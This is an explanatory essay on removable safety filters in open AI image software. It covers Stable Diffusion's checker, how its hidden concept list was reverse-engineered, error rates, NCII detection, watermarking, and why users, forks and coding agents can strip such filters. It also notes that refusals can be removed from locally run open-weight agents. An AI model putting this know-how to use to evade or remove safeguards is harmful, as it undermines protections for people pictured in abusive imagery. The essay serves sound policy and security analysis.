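# Removable misuse restrictions in open AI software

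## What a soft restriction is

A soft restriction is a technical limit that a developer builds into software to make some use of it harder, and that anyone with a copy of the software can remove. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, makes pictures from typed descriptions and came with such a restriction. A separate piece of code checks each picture for sexual content before the user sees it, and replaces the picture with a black image if it scores too high. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out how this checker operates by reading the program's public code (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). Because the program and its checker can run on a home computer, users can also edit that code on their own machines to remove the check.

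One user, Ventura, had an innocent reason to remove the filter. In *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images* ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"), posted on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models, he reported that every description he tried produced a black image, including the tutorial's example of an astronaut riding a horse. He found the filter too aggressive, removed it without needing anyone's permission, and ran the program on his own machine.

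### What the user receives

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, run, change and share. The Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, rules out conditions that depend on who the user is or what they want the software for. The legal publication Lawfare pointed out that Meta's language model Llama 3.2 doesn't meet this definition because its licence excludes any company with more than 700 million monthly users. The licence also lists forbidden uses.

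Llama 3.2 is an open-weight model, which Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) define in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* as a model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. A file of weights needs a program to feed in the user's request and turn the resulting numbers into words or pictures.

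A restriction can sit in the program or in the weights. Stable Diffusion's checker sits in the program, outside the image model. A chatbot trained to decline certain requests carries the restriction in its weights, so removing it requires altering the model. Casper and colleagues describe external filters as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and add that enough further training will also undo the safeguards inside any model. The UK's AI Safety Institute found the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

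Anyone who may copy the code may also fork the project, which means making a separate copy to change and distribute on their own. Widder, Nafus and colleagues note in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* that forking is frequent in open source. They interviewed eleven people involved with an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. An anonymous user had posted a face-swapping algorithm on the discussion site Reddit, and many projects built on it. This program's first leader copied the algorithm to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later leaders rewrote it. Forks matter to soft restrictions because once one person with the necessary skill removes a limit and shares the copy, everyone else can download it.

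None of this applies to software that the user never has a copy of. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) contrasts local deployment, in which users run a copy on their own hardware, with cloud deployment, in which the software stays on a server and users send it requests over the internet. OpenAI deployed its language model GPT-3 in the cloud. The company prohibited targeted political advertising, among other uses, and could enforce its rules by monitoring how people used the model and cutting off those who broke them (Shevlane, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*).

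The developer of a cloud service can also reverse an update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights and nobody can reliably stop the use of copies that already exist. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

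### The definition and its boundaries

A soft restriction is a technical restriction that comes with the software and that the holder can remove. Code or trained weights enforce it without human intervention. To remove it, the holder needs an ordinary computer and either some skill or a copy from which someone with that skill has already removed the restriction.

A licence term is a legal restriction, not a technical one. *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines*, which Hugging Face wrote for its image-generation library, favours OpenRAIL licences, which combine free access with restrictions on use. These restrictions may accompany every copy, but they don't change the program, so a user who breaks them gets the same picture as one who complies. Any deterrent comes from the prospect that somebody will enforce the licence.

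The same guidelines provide for "staged release", in which Hugging Face restricts access to a sensitive project's files so that the project's developers keep more control over their use. Such a rule on a hosting site can keep a person from getting the files, but it doesn't affect a copy the person already has.

Whether a restriction is soft depends on who holds the code, so a company's filter on its own server may use exactly the same code as a soft restriction. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers, explains in *Safety checking* that the image models SDXL and Flux include a safety checker, which it turns on for people who use them through its website. Those people can't edit the checker because it runs on Replicate's machines. The checker is a soft restriction for anyone who downloads it with one of the models, and for Replicate, which also holds the files. A participant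 in the study by Widder and colleagues made much the same point about deepfakes. He said that some server-based apps screen out nude pictures, which they can do because every photograph passes through a server that the operator controls. He doubted that a project without a server could do the same.

Hardware locks are the least clear-cut of the related cases. Shevlane mentions calls for manufacturers to build locks into DNA synthesisers, the machines that print genetic sequences, so that a laboratory could not print a dangerous one. Such a lock is technical and travels with the machine, like a soft restriction, but the owner cannot remove it by editing a file. They would have to open the equipment and defeat a part designed to resist tampering, which a sufficiently able owner might manage. The distinction depends on how difficult removal is, and a restriction counts as soft when removing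 it takes no more than a change to the software.

### Use controls and modification controls

Shevlane divides the controls on an AI system into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system directly, for what, when and how. Some are software features and others are procedures. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet users and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version of it.

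*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives an example that combines a use control with a modification control. A company that wants to make pornographic deepfakes harder to produce can block its image generator from making sexual imagery, which is a use control. It can then take steps to keep users from removing the block, for example by declining to open-source the system, which is a modification control. The block depends on this second control, which does not itself restrict sexual imagery.

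A soft restriction is a use control with little or no modification control to protect it. Shevlane imagines a developer who builds many safeguards into a system and then publishes everything, including the weights, code and training data. Researchers and product developers can then extend the system, but the same access lets any user remove the safeguards. In many cases, people who run a model on their own hardware can disable a filter by changing a few lines of code, according to GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse*.

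The words "little or no" allow for cases where developers give users a program but make it awkward to alter. For example, they can scramble the code, or encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls controlling locally run systems "an uphill struggle", though he does not think it hopeless. The restriction becomes less soft as this protection gets stronger, and there is no clear point at which it stops being soft.

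### Three hard cases

An image filter that is on by default, with a documented setting that turns it off, counts as a soft restriction because it is technical, it comes with the download, and the holder can remove it. It is the weakest kind, since the developer openly allows its removal. Such a filter is most useful to people who do not want to see explicit pictures and might otherwise get one by accident, and Replicate describes its own checker as a protection for users. It only briefly delays someone who wants the pictures. How people treat a filter like this is weak evidence of how they treat filters that developers mean to stay on.

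DialoGPT, a chatbot model from Microsoft, is harder to classify. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, trained it on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. They released the source code, training tools and trained model, but held back the decoding script, the code that turns the model's probabilities into sentences. In a footnote, they gave "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason. On the project's GitHub page, Microsoft offered the script by invitation only and said it was working on a way to prevent toxic replies.

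Other people wrote the missing code. By January 6, 2020, about two months after the project began, Microsoft was listing third-party substitutes on the same GitHub page. The project's website, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), mentions one that is ten lines long. In March 2020, Microsoft announced that several lines of code would be enough to chat with the model.

By the definition above, DialoGPT carried no soft restriction, because the download lacked a part that the user had to supply and contained no limit to remove. The missing code also blocked polite replies along with toxic ones, whereas a filter is meant to separate the two. Shevlane treats the case as selective disclosure, the practice of publishing some information about a system and withholding the rest, and argues that it cannot sort good uses from bad. Users get no text until they find a substitute for the missing code, and after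 that they can generate anything the model can produce. He allows that people determined enough to look for a substitute may be more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise and insecure way to control use. Like a soft restriction, the missing code did create friction, the time, skill, money or risk that a measure adds to a use. That friction largely disappeared within months, and Microsoft itself pointed users to the substitutes.

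The last case is a program that its developers deliberately keep hard to install. Widder and colleagues interviewed a minor contributor who suspected the deepfake project of doing this to weed out people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. Another participant said that users had to do quite a bit by hand to set the software up. The suspicion may well be wrong, since one of the program's developers told the interviewers that he wanted to make machine learning as accessible as possible.

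A soft restriction makes a particular use of a program harder, so a difficult installation doesn't count as one, because it makes the whole program harder to use. Like a soft restriction, the difficulty is technical, comes with every copy, and disappears once somebody writes an easy installer. But it hinders a film student as much as a harasser, because it doesn't depend on what the user intends to make. This is true even if the developers made installation difficult on purpose, and an outsider can seldom tell whether they did or simply neglected it.

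### Removal and effect

Someone who reads the code can usually tell whether a holder can remove a restriction, but not whether the restriction reduces misuse. That depends on how many people would have misused the tool, how many of those will remove the limit or look for a fork without it, and how many will turn to a different tool.

Many participants in the deepfake study did not distinguish how hard a restriction is to remove from how much misuse it prevents. They saw "no point" in a filter because anyone could take it out. One participant did make the distinction. He granted that very good programmers would remove a restriction, but still expected it to stop a lot of people, because he thought those who want to make problematic pornography care about the end result and have little interest in how the program works. Neither side had counts of users, and Widder and colleagues call for research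 into both the durability of such restrictions and their effect. A filter that takes a minute to remove may still stop people who never try to remove it, while a filter that nobody can remove will prevent very little if a rival program does the same job without one.

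## How misuse-detecting code works and errs

A detect-and-stop routine is code that checks an input or output for signs of misuse and withholds the result if it finds any. An image generator can check the typed description before making a picture, or check the finished picture. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters of both kinds in the company's hosted services. The checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 examines only the finished picture. Its developers added it to the code three days before the public release, according to Rando and colleagues.

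Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited demos on Hugging Face for the research organisation AI Forensics. In *Unmoderated by Design*, they found that the few demos that check their outputs typically still rely on this checker.

### From picture to verdict

Once Stable Diffusion has finished a picture, the checker passes it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 768 of them, and similar items get similar lists. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions, so a photograph of a horse gets an embedding close to that of the words "a horse". The developers could therefore describe in words what they wanted to block, and they stored the embeddings of 17 words and phrases with the checker.

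The checker compares the picture's embedding with each of the 17 by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For two embeddings *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, the formula is:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

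The developers set a separate threshold by hand for each of the seventeen concepts, ranging from 0.18 to 0.22 on a scale that goes up to 1. The thresholds are low because CLIP seldom gives a picture and a phrase a high score, even when they match well. The checker blocks a picture if its score for any one concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

Three more stored embeddings represent children. A match with one of these makes the rest of the check stricter but does not by itself block a picture, so an ordinary photograph of a child can pass. In the code Hugging Face published, a match adds 0.01 to the picture's score on each of the 17 sexual concepts, which has the same effect as lowering each concept's threshold by 0.01.

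An invented example, with embeddings of three numbers instead of 768, shows the arithmetic. Let the picture's embedding be (1, 2, 2) and the concept's be (6, −3, 2). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the products gives 6 − 6 + 4 = 4. The lengths are √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. The similarity is 4 / (3 × 7), or about 0.190. If the threshold for this concept is 0.195, the picture passes. If the picture also matches one of the child concepts, the threshold effectively falls to 0.185 and the checker blocks the picture.

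The same adjustment can make the checker stricter for every image. Hugging Face's programmers noted in a comment beside it that a higher value strengthens the filter but also blocks more benign images.

### What the checker covered

The 17 concepts appeared in the checker's public code only as embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers that nobody can read as a word. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the words exactly and made close guesses at the other two. A plain list from LAION, the organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training dataset, later confirmed the results and supplied the missing terms.

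All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity, so violent and gory pictures passed in the researchers' tests, including violent pictures of children. The child concepts didn't block these pictures, because they only tighten the check for sexual content. The checker also passed some sexual images it was meant to block.

The developers' own account of misuse was much wider than what the checker covers. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a description that the research group CompVis published with an early version of the model, lists graphic violence and the impersonation of people without their consent among the forbidden uses. The checker tests for neither. The list also includes sexual content shown without the consent of "the people who might see it". The checker fits this misuse best, and it concerns the consent of the viewer rather than that of the person pictured.

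### Whether to hide the list

The developers hid the concepts on purpose. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, Hugging Face contributor natolambert wrote in text for the model card that the concepts were hidden to make it less likely that somebody would reverse-engineer the filter. But the developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid them to spare users a list of explicit words.

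Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for secrecy in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. They point out that publishing a detector, or the signal it depends on, can help people evade it. Computer security researchers usually avoid this problem by telling the maker of a faulty program first and publishing after it is fixed. Mai and colleagues doubt that this works for sexual abuse imagery, because many of the services concerned profit from the abuse and would use the warning to avoid detection. They leave open whether researchers should release detectors to everyone or only to vetted groups.

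However, a user who replied to natolambert's text asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detects besides nudity. The user wrote that some people want to be sure a program won't produce certain things, and others want to know whether the filter hides too much. Rando and colleagues add that a company building a product on Stable Diffusion could not tell from the documentation that the checker ignored violence, so it had no reason to add its own check. They also worry that a secret list could conceal censorship. They draw on an old principle of cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

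For this checker, the case for openness is stronger. The secret list was easy to guess because anyone who wants to block sexual pictures will choose from a fairly short list of words, and the computing took about a minute on hardware that rents for less than a dollar. Secrecy also did little against determined misusers, who could remove the whole checker from their own copies without knowing what was on the list. It mostly kept developers and ordinary users from knowing what the checker blocked. The checker's developers reasonably wanted to spare people explicit words, but they could have said without using any that the filter covers nudity and sex but not violence. Secrecy is more useful when a detector runs on a company's server and relies on a signal that outsiders can't easily guess.

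### Harmless pictures that the checker blocks

Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. None of the 15 images they generated was explicit, but the checker blocked 8. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the stored concept "nsfw", an association nobody chose or could have predicted from the list of concepts. The researchers also mention abstract images that the checker blocked after matching them to both a child concept and nudity.

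The user learns very little from such an error. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black square. The program's message suggested trying a different description or random starting point. It did not name the concept the picture had matched, and the program could not have put that concept into words because the list was hidden.

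These examples are anecdotes, and the larger tests measure somewhat different things. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human judgements of 400 AI-generated pictures. Two people labelled each picture safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. The pictures were generated from prompts for violence, hatred and other disturbing material as well as sex, so the checker's narrow list probably explains part of its poor result.

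*UnsafeBench* (2024) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.833 on real-world images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the only kind it checks in normal use.

Any classifier that relies on nudity has difficulty with art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on works that should all have passed. Depending on the classifier, they flagged as unsafe between 21.5% and 47.9% of a set of censored contemporary artworks, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of the images from WikiArt, an online art collection. An illustrator or art student would run into such errors far more often than someone who makes landscape pictures.

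### Why nudity is a poor sign of NCII

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. A detector of sexual content tests for only one part of this definition, so it cannot distinguish NCII from sexual images of invented adults or images that a real adult agreed to. Mai and colleagues contrast NCII with sexual imagery of children, where consent is never possible and some legal definitions do not require a real child.

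It can also miss NCII in which nobody is naked. In *Position*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) mention people who used AI to remove the hijab from pictures of women. They argue that consent is independent of whether a picture is synthetic, since both synthetic and real pictures can be consensual or non-consensual. Consent is similarly independent of explicitness. A filter like Stable Diffusion's would block an artist's nude of an imaginary model but pass a clothed picture that humiliates a real woman.

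Software can at least try to establish whether the person in a picture is identifiable. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, explained the difficulties in *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast with DiResta and Klonick. Engineers developed face recognition for uses such as border checks, which compare a traveller's face with photographs in a database. Generated pictures differ from photographs in their pixels, and Redmiles said hardly anyone has studied how well face recognition works on them. It is also unclear whose judgement the software should reproduce, because the person in the picture, a close friend and a stranger who follows them online may disagree about whether it is them.

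The law does not set a number for how similar a picture must be to a person before that person counts as identifiable, and Mai and colleagues found that existing guidance does not specify this either. They describe a study that used a similarity threshold to match synthetic faces to real ones. People who looked at the matches disagreed with some of them, and some of the matched pictures had no visible face. A tattoo or a birthmark can identify somebody whose face is hidden, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested such features on synthetic images.

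### Comparing faces as well

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026), a technical note for AI Forensics, proposes a test that takes identity into account. The test is for programs that edit a photograph supplied by the user. Software compares the face in the original with the face in the result and scores their similarity. A second detector looks for sexual content in the result, either by finding body parts or by using a CLIP-based classifier that judges the whole picture. The test flags a picture if the face is still recognisably the same and the content is sexual. Open-source software for both steps already exists.

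A nude of an imaginary person would pass this test if it was made without a photograph, and so would an edit that turned the person in a photograph into somebody else. This is an improvement on the 2022 checker, which would block both. Bouchaud and Faddoul went beyond proposing the test and built a system that finds image-editing demos on Hugging Face and tests whether they undress a person. It found several that did. They also point out that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing demos use the same framework, Gradio, which lets another program send them requests automatically. This was their reply to people who had argued that nobody could moderate the demos because each one runs its author's own code.

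Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the approach can fail. The similarity threshold is arbitrary, and a standard nudity detector misses some requested content, such as clothed people in sexual poses. If the user supplies no photograph, the software has no original face to compare, so it can miss a celebrity whose face the model can already reproduce. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises celebrities, though 96% of the requests for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in their experiment concerned people who were not public figures.

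The test also cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. It would flag an edit made by an adult to a photograph of herself, or by a photographer whose model had agreed. It does not establish that the person in the original photograph exists, either. When AI Forensics tested the models behind popular demos, it used a computer-generated woman to avoid harming anyone, and a successful edit of her picture would count as a match. These errors matter less when the aim is to find out whether a demo can produce NCII than when a developer uses the test to decide which pictures a user may have.

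### When misuse is rare

The number of wrong decisions a filter makes depends on how common misuse is, as well as on the filter's error rates. As an invented example, suppose a program receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are misuse, and its filter catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 2% of the other requests.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 450 | 50 | 500 |
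| Legitimate requests | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

If 500 of 10,000 requests are misuse, a filter that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests will stop 450 misuses and 190 legitimate requests. About 30% of its blocks are mistakes, because legitimate requests far outnumber misuses. If only 50 of the 10,000 requests were misuse, the same filter would stop 45 misuses and 199 legitimate requests, and more than 80% of its blocks would be mistakes.

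Misuse is far more common than this in some places. About six in ten requests to the image-editing demos in AI Forensics' July 2026 audit sought to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody in a photograph. If all of those were misuse, fewer than 2% of this filter's blocks would be mistakes. A filter that suits a program for undressing people in photographs may therefore be a nuisance in a general drawing tool, where misuse is rarer.

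A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose the developer lowers the thresholds until the filter catches 95% of misuse, and it now blocks 6% of legitimate requests. It stops 25 more misuses than before, but also 380 more legitimate requests, and most of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

Honest users have little reason to put up with these errors. Someone who makes 100 harmless pictures would have two blocked on average, and about 87% of such users would have at least one blocked if errors were random. In practice, errors are more common for some subjects. The checker blocked more than half the pictures in the swimsuit test, and a user who keeps returning to a subject like that may conclude that the program is broken. Ventura removed the filter because every image came out black.

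The check uses computing resources even when it makes no mistakes. According to InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, the open-source image program's version of the check needs 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, and it adds about a second to each picture. It won't run on graphics cards with less than six gigabytes. Some honest users will turn the check off to save time or memory.

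### Refuse, blur or warn

Developers who can't eliminate the errors can still reduce the harm they do. Stable Diffusion replaces a flagged picture with a black image, so a user whose picture was harmless loses it. InvokeAI instead blurs the picture and adds a warning icon, so the user can see that the program made something and why it is hidden. The user can also turn the checker off in the settings. InvokeAI's developers call it an "NSFW Checker" rather than a "safety checker" because it sometimes flags innocuous images and often misses violence.

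If the software only shows a warning, the user still gets the picture. In the invented example, 190 people would see a needless message and lose nothing else, while the 450 misusers would get what they asked for unless the message changed their minds. Warnings are well suited to protecting viewers. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, left Stable Diffusion's checker out of their experiments because its false positive rate was too high for delicate image editing, but they thought it suitable for warning users and for keeping inappropriate pictures off the screen. A blur or a warning does much less for the person in an NCII picture, because the misuser wants to see the picture.

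### Marking every output

A program can also allow every request and mark every picture it makes. The mark may be a visible label or a watermark that people can't see. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes the invisible kind as a secret message that software embeds in the image and can later extract to identify it. InvokeAI offers an optional invisible watermark that spreads the word "InvokeAI" through the whole picture, and a short command reads it back. A third method attaches a signed record of the picture's origin and edits, but this record is easy to remove from the file.

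Because the program marks everything, it does not have to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests. In the example, it would block none of the 9,500 legitimate requests and none of the 500 misuses. The drawbacks for honest users are small. InvokeAI mentions moderately larger files and some complaints about image quality.

A watermark helps people who come across the picture later. A website can label the picture, and a researcher collecting photographs to train a new model can leave it out. Mai and colleagues describe how police could use the watermark on an image found on a seized device. It identifies the model that produced the image and, together with other evidence, can help police tell whether the owner made the image or only downloaded it. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, can look for its watermark in pictures that people share but can't see what they make in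 private.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture wasn't generated by AI. The picture may come from a program that doesn't add watermarks, or from a copy whose user removed the marking step. Fernandez and colleagues call this removal trivial when an open-source program adds the mark after generating the image. Mai and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether further training of a model removes watermarks. Stability AI said it was introducing authenticity marks for its hosted services, where users can't edit the code.

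Marks work best against deception. A watermark on a fake photograph of a politician can show viewers that the event never happened, and laws such as the EU's AI Act call for such labels. A watermark does much less for the victim of NCII. Qiwei and colleagues argue that the harm to her comes from people making and sharing the picture without her consent, and that it remains even when everybody knows the picture is synthetic. They add that prominent forums for sexual deepfakes already label them as fake. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, similarly found in 2024 that a label was inappropriate for such images.

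## Why the holder of the code can remove it

A program that blocks, blurs or marks its pictures usually does so with a separate piece of code, which runs once the image model has finished. The argument that users can remove this code has three premises:

1. The check runs on the user's machine.
2. The user can read and change the software on that machine.
3. The generator works without the check.

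If all of these are true, the check lasts only as long as the user leaves it in place.

The holder of the code can remove Stable Diffusion's checker because it runs on a home computer from public code. The image model finishes generating the image before the check begins and doesn't depend on the checker.

The argument is older than AI image generators. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, Schneier, a security expert, applied it to copy protection, self-deleting e-mail and online games. In each case, a company wants to control what people do with a file once it is on their computers. It has to rely on software there, and a skilled owner can study that software and disable the part that enforces the rules. Schneier mentions a Stephen King e-book that was supposedly secured against copying. Unprotected copies appeared two days after its release. Open-source developers publish their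 code, which saves the user much of the work of studying it.

### Cloud services and phone apps

The argument does not apply to a cloud service, because the check runs on the company's machine. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers and reported filtering both the typed descriptions and the finished pictures (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). The model could have produced pictures without these filters, but only OpenAI could switch them off. Schneier describes game companies that dealt with cheating in a similar way, by holding the final rounds of tournaments at trade shows, on computers they trusted.

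A closed program may run entirely on the user's own phone. Shevlane's example is augmented reality video filters, which often keep a copy of the AI software on the device. Even then, the user may be unable to read or change the program. The maker distributes it in compiled form, as processor instructions that people find very hard to read, and the phone's operating system may block an altered copy. Shevlane warns that a motivated attacker might still recover a compiled model, especially as decompiling tools improve. Many phone apps instead send requests to a server, and then the user has no more access to the check than on any other cloud service.

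The third premise does not hold when the restriction is part of the generator, because there is no separate piece of code to delete. A chatbot trained to decline certain requests is one example.

### Evasion and removal

A user can evade a filter while it is still running by finding a description or picture that it wrongly allows. Removal stops the filter from running at all. Kamachee and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's checker was vulnerable to both.

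A better detector helps against evasion because it leaves fewer mistakes for users to exploit, but it does nothing against removal. In the invented example of 10,000 requests, 500 were misuse and the filter caught 90% of them, or 450. Suppose 300 of the 500 come from people who have removed the filter. The filter then checks only the other 200 and catches 180. A perfect detector would catch all 200, but the 300 would still get through. If a share *k* of misuse passes through the filter and the filter detects a share *d* of what it checks, it stops *k* × *d* of all misuse, which is at most *k*.

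Users of a cloud service can't remove its filter, so they have to evade it. Researchers got some sexual content out of DALL-E 2 despite its safeguards. OpenAI kept updating the system as problems appeared, and each update applied to every user at once. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale.

A filter's accuracy indirectly affects whether people remove it. Ventura removed his checker because it blocked harmless pictures, and a more accurate one would have given him no reason to. If filters were more accurate, fewer honest users would want an unfiltered copy, and perhaps fewer volunteers would make one. But someone who wants the pictures a filter targets has more reason to remove it if it is accurate, because it is harder to evade.

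### One removal, many copies

Most people can't program, but they can remove a developer's restriction with a tool written by one skilled person. Schneier (2001) argues in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* that because "automation is more powerful than skill" on computers, a system that few people could break on their own is no longer secure against anyone once such a tool exists.

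The average user's skill therefore matters less than whether anyone removes the restriction and shares the result. Suppose 5,000 of a program's users have the necessary skill, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With only 100 skilled users, it is about 9.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument is much stronger for a popular program than for an obscure one.

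*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, makes a similar argument about songs and films. It assumes that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will overcome any protection on a widely distributed work, and that other people will then copy it from them. As the blog Freedom to Tinker summarised it, copy protection has to be perfect where people share files widely, because one unprotected copy is enough for everyone who wants one.

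People who use a copy without the restriction don't have to repeat the work of removing it. As another invented example, suppose that removing a restriction takes 40 hours of skilled work, and that finding and installing a copy without it takes 10 minutes. If one person does the work and 1,000 others use the result, the total time is about 207 hours, or 12.4 minutes for each of the 1,000. If the developer makes the first removal take twice as long, the average rises only to 14.8 minutes. If finding and installing a copy takes twice as long instead, the average rises to 22.4 minutes. In general, the average is *F*/*N* + *c*, where *F* is the time the first removal takes, *N* is the number of people who use a copy, and *c* is the time each of them spends finding and installing it. As *N* grows, *F*/*N* shrinks. Making the first removal harder can still have a large effect if it deters everyone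 who might have done it, or delays them for a long time.

Obtaining an unrestricted copy also takes effort. The user has to learn that one exists, find it, trust a stranger's program and get it running on suitable hardware. Biddle and colleagues write that any file-sharing network needs a way to search, and that legal action has traditionally targeted search engines. When a court made the music-sharing service Napster police its index, there was less to find and users left. Measurements of Gnutella, a network without a central index, showed that a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files. These few suppliers could serve many people, but they were also easy targets for legal action.

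Unlike songs, programs keep changing, so whoever maintains an unrestricted fork has to remove the restrictions again, or at least check that the removal still works, for each new version that users want. If the maintainer stops, users still have a working program, but it gradually falls behind the official one.

Many people were willing to do this work for image generators. Kamachee and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the developers of a model, through the sites that host it, to people who modify it and build applications for the public. After Stable Diffusion's release, volunteers quickly produced simple interfaces, ready-made configurations and versions further trained on sexual pictures. Dozens of applications eventually let people with no technical skill make NCII within minutes, so the users of an altered model need very little of the skill that went into altering it. The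 volunteers did far more than remove a filter, however, so it is unclear from this case what removal alone contributed.

### Programming skill and coding agents

GovAI described removing many local filters as a matter of changing a few lines of code, so even the first person to remove a restriction may not need to be a skilled programmer. Skill is more likely to be necessary where the developer has deliberately made removal difficult.

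Coding agents have since reduced the skill needed in both cases. A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then writes, runs and corrects code on its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would take on tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas a programmer needs only minutes to change a few lines. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the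 abilities that matter for AI research and development were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

A time horizon does not directly measure how well an agent removes filters. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Results inside companies also vary by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that agents also remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. But removing a simple filter requires little judgement, and the user can see at once whether the program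 now shows the picture. In these respects, it is closer to the tasks on which agents do well.

The company behind an agent can train it to refuse such requests, but this is hard to do well. The request is often innocent, as Ventura's would have been, and the agent cannot determine what the user will do with the altered program. People can also run an open-weight agent on their own computers, where they can remove its refusals too.

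Agents probably make the least difference to popular programs, since somebody would have removed the restriction from those anyway. They matter more for obscure programs. In the example above, a program with 100 skilled users had a 9.5% chance that one of them would remove the restriction and share the result. If agents made 5,000 of its users capable of the work, and each was as likely to do it as each of the original 100, the chance would rise to 99.3%. Agents also help people who would rather alter their own copy than trust a stranger's, and they cut the work of keeping a fork up to date.

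### Why a release cannot be recalled

Developers can't take back a system they have released. Shevlane considers this a serious problem because the system's effects are hard to predict beforehand and may change later, for example when somebody invents a complementary technology.

The developer of a downloaded program can publish a better filter but, unlike the operator of a cloud service, can't make anyone use it. Automatic updates don't solve this, because a user who can remove the filter can also remove the code that fetches updates. The user can also remove any code that reports how the program is used, so the developer may never learn of the misuse.

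Correcting a dataset can take years, and the correction does not change systems already trained on the original. LAION introduced its dataset in March 2022. Researchers found sexual abuse images of children in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then, developers had trained many systems on the original data. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of those systems, including versions of Stable Diffusion, are still in common use.

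In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on data filtered to exclude adult content. People who wanted to make such content complained, but they could keep using the old version.

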